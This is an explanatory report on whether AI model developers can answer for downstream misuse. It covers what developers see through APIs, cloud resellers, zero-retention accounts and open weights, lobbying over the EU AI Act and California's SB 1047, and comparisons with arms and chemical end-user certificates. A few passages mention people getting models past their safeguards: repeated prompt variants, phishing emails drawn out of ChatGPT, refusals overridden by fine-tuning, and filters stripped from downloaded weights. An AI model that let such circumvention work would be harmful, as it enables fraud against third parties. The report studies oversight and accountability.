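# Can AI model developers be held accountable for uses they cannot observe?

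## What a developer can see after a model is released

A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of data, that can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software and answering questions about medicine. The organisation that trains and releases the model, called the model developer, rarely decides what people use it for. Other businesses build products on the model, and some of the people who use those products do harm. The chance of such harm after release is called downstream risk. Developers have often argued that they cannot manage this risk because they do not see the uses it comes from. Whether that is a good argument depends partly on what a developer can see after release, which varies a great deal with how the customer gets access to the model.

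### From developer to end user

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and company knowledge. The user's habits and settings then shape it further. A chain like this can have five roles. The model developer, which EU law calls the provider, trains the model. A cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google Cloud, sells access to it from its own data centres. A downstream developer modifies the model or builds a product on it. A deployer, such as a bank that puts the chatbot on its website, uses the finished system in its own work. The end user is the person or program whose requests the model answers. One company can hold several roles. For example, Google trains its own models and also resells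 those of Anthropic, the maker of Claude.

Downstream developers are the most varied group, ranging from individuals to large corporations. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) includes anyone who changes another party's model by fine-tuning (further training on new examples), scaffolding (wrapping software around it) or other means. Few of them take on the original developer's legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that modifies a model itself becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

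Engler and Renda (2022), in *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, sorted AI value chains into seven types, from a firm that builds and uses its own system to chains of three or more companies. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, examined who has knowledge and control in each type. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and answers queries has a lot of control over how the model is used. A developer that sells the complete system, including the model, has less knowledge and less control.

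Each organisation in the chain can generally see and control only what it manages, according to Neumann and Singh. Researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which an organisation cannot see what others are doing. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the standing instructions that a business places ahead of every user's message, and concludes that each organisation can see only the instructions it wrote. That conclusion is too strong for a model developer that runs its own servers, because the business's instructions arrive there along with the user's message. It holds better for the business, which does not see what the developer has added.

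Neither a model's developer nor a business building on that model can fully see what the other does. Engler and Renda warned of such businesses selling systems that they "cannot fully observe, let alone control". It is harder to say how much of the world's AI use falls under each arrangement. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on relationships between these organisations as relatively underdeveloped.

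### Identity, purpose, content, outcome

"Visibility" can mean at least four things, and a developer may have one without the others. Identity is who the customer is and, separately, who is using the model. Stated purpose is what the customer has said the model is for. Content is the text, images and files that go into the model and come out of it. Outcome is what happens in the world afterwards.

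A developer can verify a company's identity without knowing anything about what its staff ask, or have a full transcript from a user it has no way to find. Even a full transcript may not reveal the user's purpose. A request for a polite note telling customers about new bank details reads the same whether it comes from an accounts clerk or a thief.

The outcome is the hardest of the four to learn because the harm usually happens elsewhere, after the conversation has ended. The developer hears of it if a victim, a customer, a journalist or the police report it. Brown therefore recommends formal routes for reporting faults back up the chain, much as users file bug reports with software makers. Developers can see slightly more when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks with other software. If the model sends an email, the mail program's confirmation comes back to it as text,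 but nothing comes back to show whether the recipient lost any money.

### The release channels

According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through an API (an interface that lets customers' software send requests to a model on someone else's servers), through a cloud service, in a public repository, or as a copy on the customer's own machines. This section starts with the developer's own chat product, because the developer runs every part of it.

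A developer has the user's account and conversations in its own chat product. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it routinely keeps inputs and outputs on its consumer plans. Users don't have to declare a purpose, though many reveal one in what they type.

With an API, the customer is typically an organisation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by default keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and longer where the law or the protection of others requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text by type of risk. A customer's purpose comes up mainly when the customer wants something unusual. For example, OpenAI has a special access programme for life-science customers who meet its criteria and whose work needs a less restricted model.

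When another company builds a product on a developer's API, the developer still receives the content of each request but not the end user's name. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that the business attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, made by hashing a username or email address (scrambling it so that OpenAI cannot read it). The code lets OpenAI link one person's requests and block that person. OpenAI warns users of its cybersecurity models that, if the code is missing, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access because of one user's behaviour. A blocked user may also be able to open a new account, and OpenAI leaves it to the business to prevent that.

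What a developer can see when a cloud company resells its model varies, even within one service. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry service and promises customers that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft employees review what the company's abuse detection flags. Foundry also sells Claude, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Anthropic as the operator that runs the model and processes the data.

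AWS's Bedrock service had a standing policy of sharing no customer data with model developers, set out in AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, AWS at first required customers to accept a setting that let it pass their data to the developer. Customers objected. InfoQ (2026) quoted the security researcher Chris Farris, who argued that Bedrock's entire value was its neutrality between companies and model developers. By November, AWS had labelled the setting "legacy" and was telling customers, in AWS's *Data retention*, that it does not share their content with model developers. AWS now stores Fable 5 traffic itself for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag.

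AWS reviews content only where a model's developer requires human review as a condition of access, as Anthropic did. A developer can therefore require review without doing it itself. The arrangement on Google Cloud is less clear. In text from August 2026, Google Cloud tells Fable 5 customers that they must share their data with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's own page, as of October, the data stays in Google's cloud. The later page is probably more reliable. Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for most other outside models on its platform.

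Zero data retention is an arrangement under which the developer keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that its staff cannot review their content, with an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse. The content still passes through OpenAI's servers, and automated checks examine each interaction as it goes by. What they cannot do is set Tuesday's request beside Monday's. Account and billing records remain. For its most capable models Anthropic has required 30 days' retention from most customers since June 2026, on the ground that some attacks show only across many requests, as when somebody sends hundreds of variants of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. (Both companies are developing ways to look for such patterns without their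 staff reading the text.)

In a customer-run or isolated installation, the model sits on machines the developer cannot reach. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude, the company has no visibility, no technical ability to intervene and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). The Associated Press report carried by Newsday specified classified military networks. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, since it was fighting the government's claim that it was a supply chain risk, but its account is consistent with the purpose of isolation, which is to keep outsiders out. Anthropic could not see what went into or came out of the model, or what resulted from its use. It did know who the customer was and had some idea of the purpose, since the dispute had begun over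 its usage policies, which rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Developers can see the least about how a model is used when people download its weights, the trained numbers that make up an open-weight model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without contacting the developer, and Brown points out that this makes it difficult even to keep a list of users. Publishing the weights lets outsiders examine the model, but Neumann and Singh note that the software others build around it can stay hidden. A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells access to it may be able to see the requests.

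| Channel | Identity | Stated purpose | Content of requests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chat product | Account holder | Only what the user types | Yes, stored | Only if reported |
| Developer's API | Customer organisation | Mainly for special access | Yes, up to 30 days by default at OpenAI | Only if reported |
| Product built on the API | The business; end user at most as a code | The product's, from its instructions | Yes, as the business sends it | Only if reported |
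| Cloud reseller | Mostly held by the reseller | Mostly held by the reseller | Depends on the contract; often none | Only if reported |
| Zero-retention account | Customer organisation | Whatever the customer gave when applying | Automated check in passing; no stored copy | Only if reported |
| Isolated installation | Contracting customer | From the contract | None | Only if reported |
| Downloaded weights | None | None | None | Only if reported |

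The last column is the same in every row because a developer with complete transcripts depends on reports of actual harm as much as one that has published its weights. The developer's ability to connect a report to a record of how the model was used does vary from row to row.

### The same fraud through four channels

Suppose a man wants to impersonate a building firm so that its customers pay their invoices into his account. He needs forty convincing emails, each slightly different.

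He starts with a chat product, so the developer has his account and all forty drafts. One draft might pass for honest office work, but forty notices of changed bank details look much more suspicious when they are addressed to strangers in the name of a firm he shows no sign of working for. A classifier or a human reviewer could notice this, and the developer could close the account, but the developer still wouldn't know whether he had sent any of the emails.

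Next he tries a start-up's app for writing business correspondence. The model developer receives the same drafts, along with the start-up's instructions, which describe a legitimate product. If the start-up attaches user identifiers, the developer can tell that one user wrote all forty drafts; otherwise they are mixed in with other users' letters. The start-up knows more, since it has his login, perhaps his payment card, and, if the app also sends the emails, the recipients' addresses. In practice, the developer can alert the start-up or threaten to cut off its access. It may not be able to block the man directly, because OpenAI's published grounds for blocking an identifier currently cover biology and chemistry, not fraud.

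At work, he uses his employer's zero-retention account. An automated check examines each draft separately, and each on its own is an ordinary business email. Unless the check flags one, the developer keeps only the employer's name and a record of usage. The employer may have its own logs, and using them is its job, because OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

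Finally he downloads a model and runs it on his laptop. The developer receives nothing, so it cannot see the fraud. The fraud is still visible elsewhere, because the emails pass through a mail service and the money through a bank.

### Answering for what nobody watched

Accountability, responsibility and legal liability are different things, so it would be hasty to conclude that the developer can answer for the first case but not for the last.

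Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct and bear the consequences. Much of the writing on AI takes its definition from the scholar Mark Bovens. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) notes that, for Bovens, accountability is always a relation. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (2022) lists five parts of it: an actor, a forum to which the actor must answer, the relationship between them, what the actor must account for and on what terms, and the possible consequences. The forum may be a regulator, a court, a customer or the public. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022), the forum questions the actor, passes judgment and can impose a punishment.

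None of the five parts requires the actor to have seen the harmful act. A regulator could ask the developer of the downloaded model about conduct the developer did observe, which is its own. For example, the regulator could ask whether the developer tested how readily the model writes scam emails, what it found and why it released the model anyway.

Responsibility here means having a task, such as testing the model, checking customers or supervising staff. Several parties can share it, and in the employer's case at least two do. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. A developer's inability to observe uses directly weakens the case for responsibility based on knowledge. It probably also weakens the cases based on control and capacity to prevent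 harm, since it is hard to control or prevent what one cannot detect. It does not affect the case based on contribution. Dividing responsibility this way is hard because some risks arise only from the interaction of several companies' components, not from any single company's decision.

Legal liability is narrower still, and exists where the law requires someone to pay damages or accept a penalty. A developer might fail in its responsibility to test whether its model would write scams, have to answer for that failure before a parliamentary committee, and still owe the defrauded customers no damages.

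A developer that cannot see a particular use may still be able to foresee that kind of use. OpenAI tells businesses that build on its models that it is "likely some users will eventually try" to break its policies through their products, a prediction it can make without knowing who those users will be. Brown describes a similar idea in the treatment of medicines and chemicals, where the law normally does not hold producers liable for misuse but increasingly pushes them to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuses". These are uses outside the intended purpose that a supplier should expect from ordinary human behaviour.

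Williams and colleagues think it unlikely that an original developer can predict the risks of every later modification. General kinds of misuse are easier to predict than particular cases. It is almost certain that somebody will use a capable writing model for payment fraud, but no developer could know in advance that this man will write to these forty customers. Although a developer can't close his account without seeing him, it can anticipate people like him and test the model for fraud, or train it to refuse, before publishing the weights. Williams and colleagues warn, however, that a downstream developer can potentially override those refusals.

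## The claim that developers cannot manage downstream risk

Developers and their trade associations argued that they could not manage downstream risk while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the product-safety law for AI adopted in 2024. The European Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. Systems for immigration control or education counted as high risk, and their suppliers took on strict duties. The draft relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its supplier describes in instructions, marketing and technical documents. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released ten months before the draft, had no intended purpose, and they compare adding such models to the law to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

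In May 2022 the French government, then chairing the talks among EU governments, tried to include general-purpose AI systems anyway. Its text, quoted in Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), extended some of the duties to general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". Since people may use a general-purpose system for almost anything, this wording could have covered nearly all of them.

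### The case in Brussels

On 27 September 2022, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for makers of business software, led ten associations in a joint statement against extending the EU AI Act to general-purpose AI. The associations argued that this would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on ...", harm open-source development and slow the uptake of AI (BSA, 2022). BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi, quoted in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'* (Morrison, 2022), wanted each duty to go to the organisation best placed to meet it.

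OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper the same month, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote, though it acknowledged that customers could use the model's capabilities for high-risk purposes. Google and Microsoft similarly argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk task.

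A year later the associations asked for less. Fifteen of them, including BSA, DOT Europe and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, signed the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) on 29 September. They now accepted rules for general-purpose models in high-risk applications, but wanted developers to be free "to forbid high-risk uses or to limit liability for actions by third parties". CCIA Europe, the computer industry association that led the effort, wanted no rules on the underlying technology itself. Six groups (BSA, CCIA, the Developers Alliance, DOT Europe, eco and ITI) made much the same case on 27 November in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). They also asked for a formal way for developers to inform deployers of a model's capabilities and limitations.

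Google gave its reasoning in more detail that October, in a non-paper (an informal position paper for negotiators) called *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Safety and the effect on people's rights, Google argued, "depend on the specific use" of a model in an application. It doubted that anyone could even count a model's users, because many other companies' products may contain the same model. Yet Google also wrote that what drives risk is the "a priori presence of harmful capabilities", which are capabilities the model has before anybody uses it. It recommended performance tests, likening them to crash tests for cars, and accepted that developers might do internal red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. (A *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023) recommended such tests the next month in nearly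 the same words.)

Google's two positions are compatible, since a capability does no harm until somebody uses it. But a company that can test its model for dangerous capabilities can manage part of the downstream risk without observing how customers use the model.

Both 2023 joint statements argue that risk comes from use, and neither relies on what developers can see. Developers made the argument about visibility more openly later, when the EU was drafting a code of practice to go with the Act. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a group of model developers objected to monitoring duties, saying they cannot directly access some business customers' data. They added that a company whose models run only on other firms' systems cannot keep monitoring a model once it has been retired. They asked to be free to offer alternatives, such as scanning tools for customers to run themselves.

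### The case in California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safeguards against "critical harms", in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). These included mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

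The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against the bill, objected in a March letter that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control", and argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm (CalChamber, 2024). In June, ICLE (2024), a law and economics research centre, published a letter warning of liability for "actions beyond their control". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune (2024) that no developer could be expected "to predict every possible use of their model". Eight members of Congress from California, whom NetChoice (2024) quoted in a joint letter, thought it unreasonable to ask a developer to "completely control what end users do". Meta also protested, according to Government Technology.

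Some of these objections were to wording that later changed. An early version required a developer to affirm that its model had no hazardous capability. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* complained, with some justice, that this forced developers to imagine "every conceivable negative outcome". By August, as NetChoice acknowledges in its letter, the bill required "reasonable care", a much lower standard. A driver who takes reasonable care, for example, may still hit somebody and owe no damages. Yet CCIA (2024) still warned of liability for "failing to guarantee against harmful uses of their models by third parties" in its September request for a veto.

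Supporters of the bill disputed other descriptions of it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in an open letter to Li that her account did not match his understanding of what the bill required. Bengio (2024), a pioneer of deep learning, pointed out that developers had to be able to shut down only the models under their control. The drafters had made that exception so that open-source developers could comply.

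### The argument as a whole

The arguments made in Brussels and California can be combined into one:

1. People can put a general-purpose model to an unlimited number of uses.
2. The developer cannot know which of these uses will occur.
3. Nobody should have to answer for what they cannot know or control.
4. So the duties belong to whoever chooses the use.

This is a reconstruction, and some signatories might reject some of its steps. Much of the best support for it comes from outside the industry's letters. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a position paper by the Mozilla Foundation, which wanted duties for the original developers too, describes a company that uses a model through an API to summarise job applicants' writing samples and fine-tunes it on samples from earlier applicants. The model's developer is unlikely to know exactly what the company is doing. It has never seen the fine-tuning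 data, so it can't properly test whether the summaries are accurate for this purpose, and it can't decide when a human recruiter should check them, but the company can do both.

Managing downstream risk also takes lawyers and testers, and a large company can spread their cost over millions of customers. A university group that publishes a model for free has no revenue to pay them with, and no contract with the people who download its work. Mozilla's paper warns that full liability would make such groups wary of publishing, leaving research in the hands of large commercial companies and further from public scrutiny. Li similarly argued that academics and small companies that depend on models other people release would lose access if the big developers became defensive.

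SB 1047's $100 million threshold answers part of this worry. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, says the vast majority of start-ups would have had few or no new duties. It adds that developers could still have released covered models openly after testing them and reasonably judging the risk. The threshold does not answer Li's point, because a rule that binds only a small company's supplier can still hurt the company. The bill never took effect, so it is hard to know how much small companies would have suffered.

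### What a developer can know in advance

Nobody could list every use of a general-purpose model. Whether this supports the developer's argument depends on what "know which uses will occur" means.

The claim could mean that a developer cannot know every use, as in Li's version. That is true, but few laws require developers to. A toy maker can't predict everything a child will do with a toy, but still has to consider the risk of choking. The claim could also mean that a developer cannot identify any harmful kind of use in advance. That is false, though it would be a good excuse if it were true. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a scholarly article, lists large-scale phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords) and ransomware among the likely misuses.

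Companies have also shown that they can anticipate misuse. OpenAI's 2022 white paper described precautions the company was already taking, including a ban on generating images of specific individuals and work on tools to detect AI-made pictures. The company suggested these should be enough to keep its models out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI was boasting about its safety work while refusing to accept it as a legal minimum. On that reading, OpenAI and its critics agreed that developers could take precautions, even though they disagreed about whether the law should require them.

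Harms that have not yet happened are harder to judge. In March 2025, a group of experts advising California argued that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The comparison is less helpful for judging how likely a harm is than how severe it would be. The same experts called the evidence at the time on AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons inconclusive. A developer can therefore have good reason to test for a danger even if it cannot quantify the risk.

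In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, a statement to the German parliament's digital committee, Catelijne Muller (2023) of the organisation ALLAI examined the draft Act's requirements for high-risk systems. She looked for those a developer would struggle to meet because it did not know how customers would use its model. In her preliminary assessment there were only a few, and some requirements could be met only by the developer. Muller was arguing for regulation, and she did not consider whether anybody could meet the requirements at all. Her test is still better than a general appeal to unlimited uses, because it is based on what each duty requires a person to know.

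### What a developer can do without watching

Developers control several things that affect downstream risk. The principle that people should not answer for what they cannot know or control is attractive, but it therefore protects developers less than it seems to.

Developers can reduce some downstream risks without observing how their models are used. Through refusal training, a developer can make a model decline certain requests, and the model will then decline them on a customer's server as well as on the developer's own. A developer can also limit access before any use takes place, by withholding a dangerous capability from the general public or offering it only to approved customers. It can state in its documentation that a model summarises some kinds of writing badly, so that a recruiter doesn't rely on the model for those.

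Developers' safeguards can fail. Perrigo noted in 2023 that researchers had got ChatGPT to write phishing emails despite its safeguards. Google acknowledged in a non-paper that some forms of release may allow people to remove a model's safety filters, which is a particular problem with downloadable weights. Safeguards are also harder to improve when the developer cannot see how people get round them. OpenAI told the Commission in March 2023 that "learning by operating", its name for releasing models and adjusting them in response to public use, was very important. A developer that sees nothing after release cannot learn this way, but it can still test before release.

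Another problem with applying the principle to developers is that they partly choose how little they see. A company decides whether to publish a model's weights, sell through a cloud reseller or offer zero data retention. It may have excellent reasons for each choice, especially customers' privacy. But someone who chose not to know something, and could have foreseen the consequences, has a weaker excuse than someone who had no way of finding out.

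The law can also leave a developer unaware of accidents involving its model. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), by the regulation think tank CERRE, explains that developers of the most powerful models, those the Act classes as having systemic risk, must monitor them after release and report serious incidents. Other model developers have no comparable duty, and the Act does not require them and the businesses downstream of them to tell each other about serious incidents. CERRE thinks lawmakers may have wanted to reduce the burden and put responsibility on the parties with better information. The formal reporting routes that Brown recommends would help inform developers without anyone having to read customers' conversations.

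### Whether the duties belong to whoever chooses the use

Even if a developer should not answer for uses it cannot know about or control, it doesn't follow that all the duties fall on those downstream. The developer is still responsible for its own conduct, and the business that chooses the use may know very little about the model.

Ten non-profit organisations, including Access Now and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, wrote in their *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022) that businesses using a model generally cannot change how it behaves and do not know what design choices the developer made. A flaw in one model can turn up in several hundred products. The organisations still wanted those businesses to bear some responsibility. They thought the businesses were best placed to handle human oversight, record-keeping and further testing for their own use,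 especially where the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that use.

In Mozilla's recruitment example, the recruiter would have trouble documenting the data behind the original model, because the developer holds that data and may regard it as a trade secret. So neither company can meet all the requirements alone. Mozilla argues that the developer should meet every requirement it can and give the recruiter the information it needs to meet the rest.

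The argument about small companies also supports both sides. Strict duties on developers could burden a small developer. But if developers have no duties, the duties fall on their customers, many of which are also small businesses. Muller thought this could make such businesses reluctant to use general-purpose models at all. Quattrocchi's principle that duties should go to whoever can best meet them is sensible. If it is applied to each duty separately, some duties go to the developer and some to the deployer.

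### How contracts move the risk

Some people expected the market to protect downstream businesses. They reasoned that a small company that had to meet safety standards would buy only from developers that offered information and guarantees. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, checked whether developers offered these in *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), which compared the October 2023 terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI.

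All five companies supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties, including any of quality, reliability or accuracy, and excluded liability for most types of damages. Four capped any remaining liability at $200 or less, or at the price the customer had paid. Many of the terms also required customers to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover its losses if somebody else brings a claim. Most of these indemnities applied only where the customer had broken the terms. Anthropic's was the broadest and covered essentially any claim connected with a business's access to its models, even if the business had done nothing wrong. The Institute noted that consumer law in some countries overrides such clauses, but that this is less likely in deals between businesses.

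These terms date from 2023, so they are evidence of how developers were allocating risk during the negotiations over the Act, not of what they offer today. Under the rules that industry wanted then, the recruiter in Mozilla's example would have had to meet the legal requirements using a model with no promise of accuracy. If the model was at fault, the recruiter could have expected to recover very little.

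Developers can also use contracts to forbid risky uses, as the September 2023 statement proposed. Mozilla's paper warned that a developer might escape responsibility just by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. A ban can still be worth having, because an honest customer will probably comply. Microsoft's *Innovating in line with the European Union's AI Act* describes contract changes that make clear to customers that they may not engage in practices the Act prohibits. But Bengio gave the example of an openly released model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images. The developer's terms forbade this, but by then it could not take the model back.

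Forbidding a use also makes it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) observed in September that guidance on the Act suggests usage restrictions may not be enough to show that a use was unauthorised or unforeseeable, and asked what else a supplier must do.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People who argue that developers "cannot manage" downstream risk may mean any of four things, and a developer could be right about one and wrong about the others.

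**Developers cannot identify users.** Google's doubt about counting a model's users is one form of this claim. The claim is plainly true of downloaded weights and mostly false of a developer's own chat product. In other cases, it depends on how much accounts, customers' declarations and identity checks reveal about users, and how easily people can give false information.

**Developers cannot detect misuse.** Detecting misuse is separate from identifying the user, because a classifier can flag a scam email without knowing who asked for it. The relevant evidence is how much misuse the monitoring catches, how many innocent customers it flags, and whether it can work without exposing customers' data to the developer. By offering scanning tools for customers to run, the model developers conceded that someone could look for misuse even where they could not.

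**Developers cannot prevent misuse.** House Science Committee Democrats, opposing SB 1047, called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and considered the available standards and evaluations badly underdeveloped. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, also questioned the bill's assumption that developers could assure the safety of their models. This objection would apply equally to a developer that read every conversation, so it has little to do with visibility. It is a good argument against making developers certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker one against requiring precautions, which can be worthwhile even if they stop only some misuse. If nobody can yet tell whether a powerful model is safe, that is also a reason to be careful about releasing it.

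One version of the claim is that developers cannot fairly be made to pay for downstream harm. Evidence can show whether a harm was foreseeable, what it would have cost to prevent and who could have prevented it most cheaply, but the rest is a judgement about fairness. Someone could fully accept this claim and still want developers to answer for their own conduct in ways other than payment.

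## Asking customers to declare who they are and what they will do

Asking customers is the simplest way for a supplier to learn who they are and what they want. Governments have long required exporters of weapons and sensitive chemicals to obtain an end-user declaration, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. Officials have sometimes travelled abroad to check whether buyers kept their promises. AI developers now ask similar questions of customers who want their most capable models.

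### How an end-user certificate works

Suppose a company wants to sell rifles to a foreign army and needs an export licence from its own government. It first asks the army for an end-user certificate. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths 2010), a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes what a certificate should contain under the main international guidelines. The certificate identifies the exporter, the end user, the goods, the quantity and the country of final destination. In it, the army states what it will use the rifles for and promises not to use them for anything else. Some exporting states also want a promise not to re-export. A named official signs and dates the document. A private buyer may sign its own statement, or its government may issue an import licence instead.

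The exporter includes the certificate in its application to the licensing authority. Officials there should confirm that the document is genuine and judge whether the buyer is likely to pass the rifles on, though Bromley and Griffiths found that scrutiny was often poor. Sweden makes forgery harder by printing its own forms on banknote paper and receiving the signed copy through its embassy in the buyer's country. The buyer's government may certify that the rifles arrived, and the exporting state may also send inspectors later if the buyer has agreed to let them in.

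The consequences of a false statement depend on where the person who made it is. Prosecutors can charge an exporter who is in their own country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. One man who filed false export papers for a stolen-car smuggling operation got six months of home confinement and a $4,000 fine.

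Foreign buyers are harder to punish, so the usual penalty is to make future supplies harder to get. The Bureau can put a foreign company on its Unverified List if officials could not establish that it was a genuine buyer. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for sales to that company, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. They must also get another signed statement from the company before selling it anything that needs no licence.

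### Certificates for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, has its own version of the certificate for what it calls Schedule 3 chemicals. Industry uses these in large quantities, but they can also serve as weapons or as ingredients for them. Phosgene, for example, goes into plastics and was a poison gas in the First World War. When a member state transfers such a chemical to a country outside the treaty, it must require a certificate from that country's government. The treaty text, reproduced in Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, lists five things the certificate must state:

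- that the recipients will use the chemicals only for purposes the treaty allows
- that they will not transfer them again
- the types and quantities
- the end uses
- the names and addresses of the end users

A government therefore vouches for the factory that will use the chemical. Under the American rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 1999), the exporter must obtain the certificate from the importing country's foreign ministry or another agency that its government has designated. One certificate can cover several shipments until the buyer has received the total quantity. The exporter must send a copy to the Commerce Department within seven days of the export, so the department may first see it when the chemicals are already at sea. Some sales also need a licence, and officials examine those sales beforehand.

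The treaty's rule on these transfers does not require anyone to visit the factory, and the treaty's inspectors have no right to enter plants in countries that have not joined. Practice also varies between countries. The Government of Kosovo's *End-User Statements for Chemical Weapons Convention Schedule 3 Chemicals* contains a form that the end user signs itself. In about 2012 the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, counted 117 member states (62%) whose national law required a certificate.

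### What inspectors found

Traffickers can forge certificates, but the Small Arms Survey (2008), a research project in Geneva, found that many of the certificates they use are real ones bought from corrupt officials. Careless drafting also makes certificates easier to misuse. Bromley and Griffiths reproduce one, allegedly from Chad, that has no government seal, serial number or exporter's name, so any number of dealers could have used it. They also describe a Swiss import certificate from 2005 for 30,000 assault rifles that were then in Bosnia. Only 4,272 of the rifles reached Switzerland, and thousands went to Iraqi government forces. The broker maintained that somebody else had used the paperwork without his knowledge.

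A genuine certificate from a real government can also prove worthless. *Post-shipment Control Measures* (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin, 2020) describes three Swiss cases. Howitzers that Switzerland had sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in Morocco in 2005, and ammunition it had sold to Qatar turned up in Libya in 2011. In 2012 Swiss hand grenades appeared in Syria, and investigators found that the Emirates had passed them to Jordan in breach of the certificate. Switzerland had been adding an inspection clause to its certificates since 2006 but first used it in 2012, in the Emirates. By 2020 it had carried out 46 inspections in 32 countries.

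Each Swiss inspection takes six to nine months to arrange and complete. Switzerland doesn't inspect ammunition because soldiers use it up, even though some had leaked. Buyers can also refuse to cooperate. Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors* reports that Jordan did not fully cooperate with a Swiss delegation despite its obligations. Few countries carry out inspections. SIPRI (2021) counted at least eight besides the United States that had completed one or more.

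The United States checks far more, through the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which investigates foreign buyers of American defence goods before and after delivery. In fiscal year 2025 the programme closed more than 350 cases and rated 27% of them unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share had been more than one-third the year before. The most common reason in 2025 was that the foreign party refused to cooperate (55 cases). In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Most of these findings mean that officials could not establish that the buyer had kept its promise. Officials less often prove that a buyer broke its promise. In 2019 the programme carried out 102 inspections and documented five unauthorised re-exports or transfers, according to Varisco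 and colleagues.

The Commerce Department rated 6% of its checks unfavourable, against 27% at the State Department, but the two departments classify checks differently. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) covers 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that related mainly to Russia or Belarus. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Commerce counts buyers who won't cooperate or can't be found as unverified, while the State Department counts them as unfavourable. Commerce's unfavourable and unverified checks together come to 132 of 676, or about 20%.

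Officials check buyers when something looks risky, and the State Department chooses whom to check partly by using a watch list of about 295,000 names. The share of all buyers who break their word is therefore probably lower than either 20% or 27%, but nobody can calculate it from these samples.

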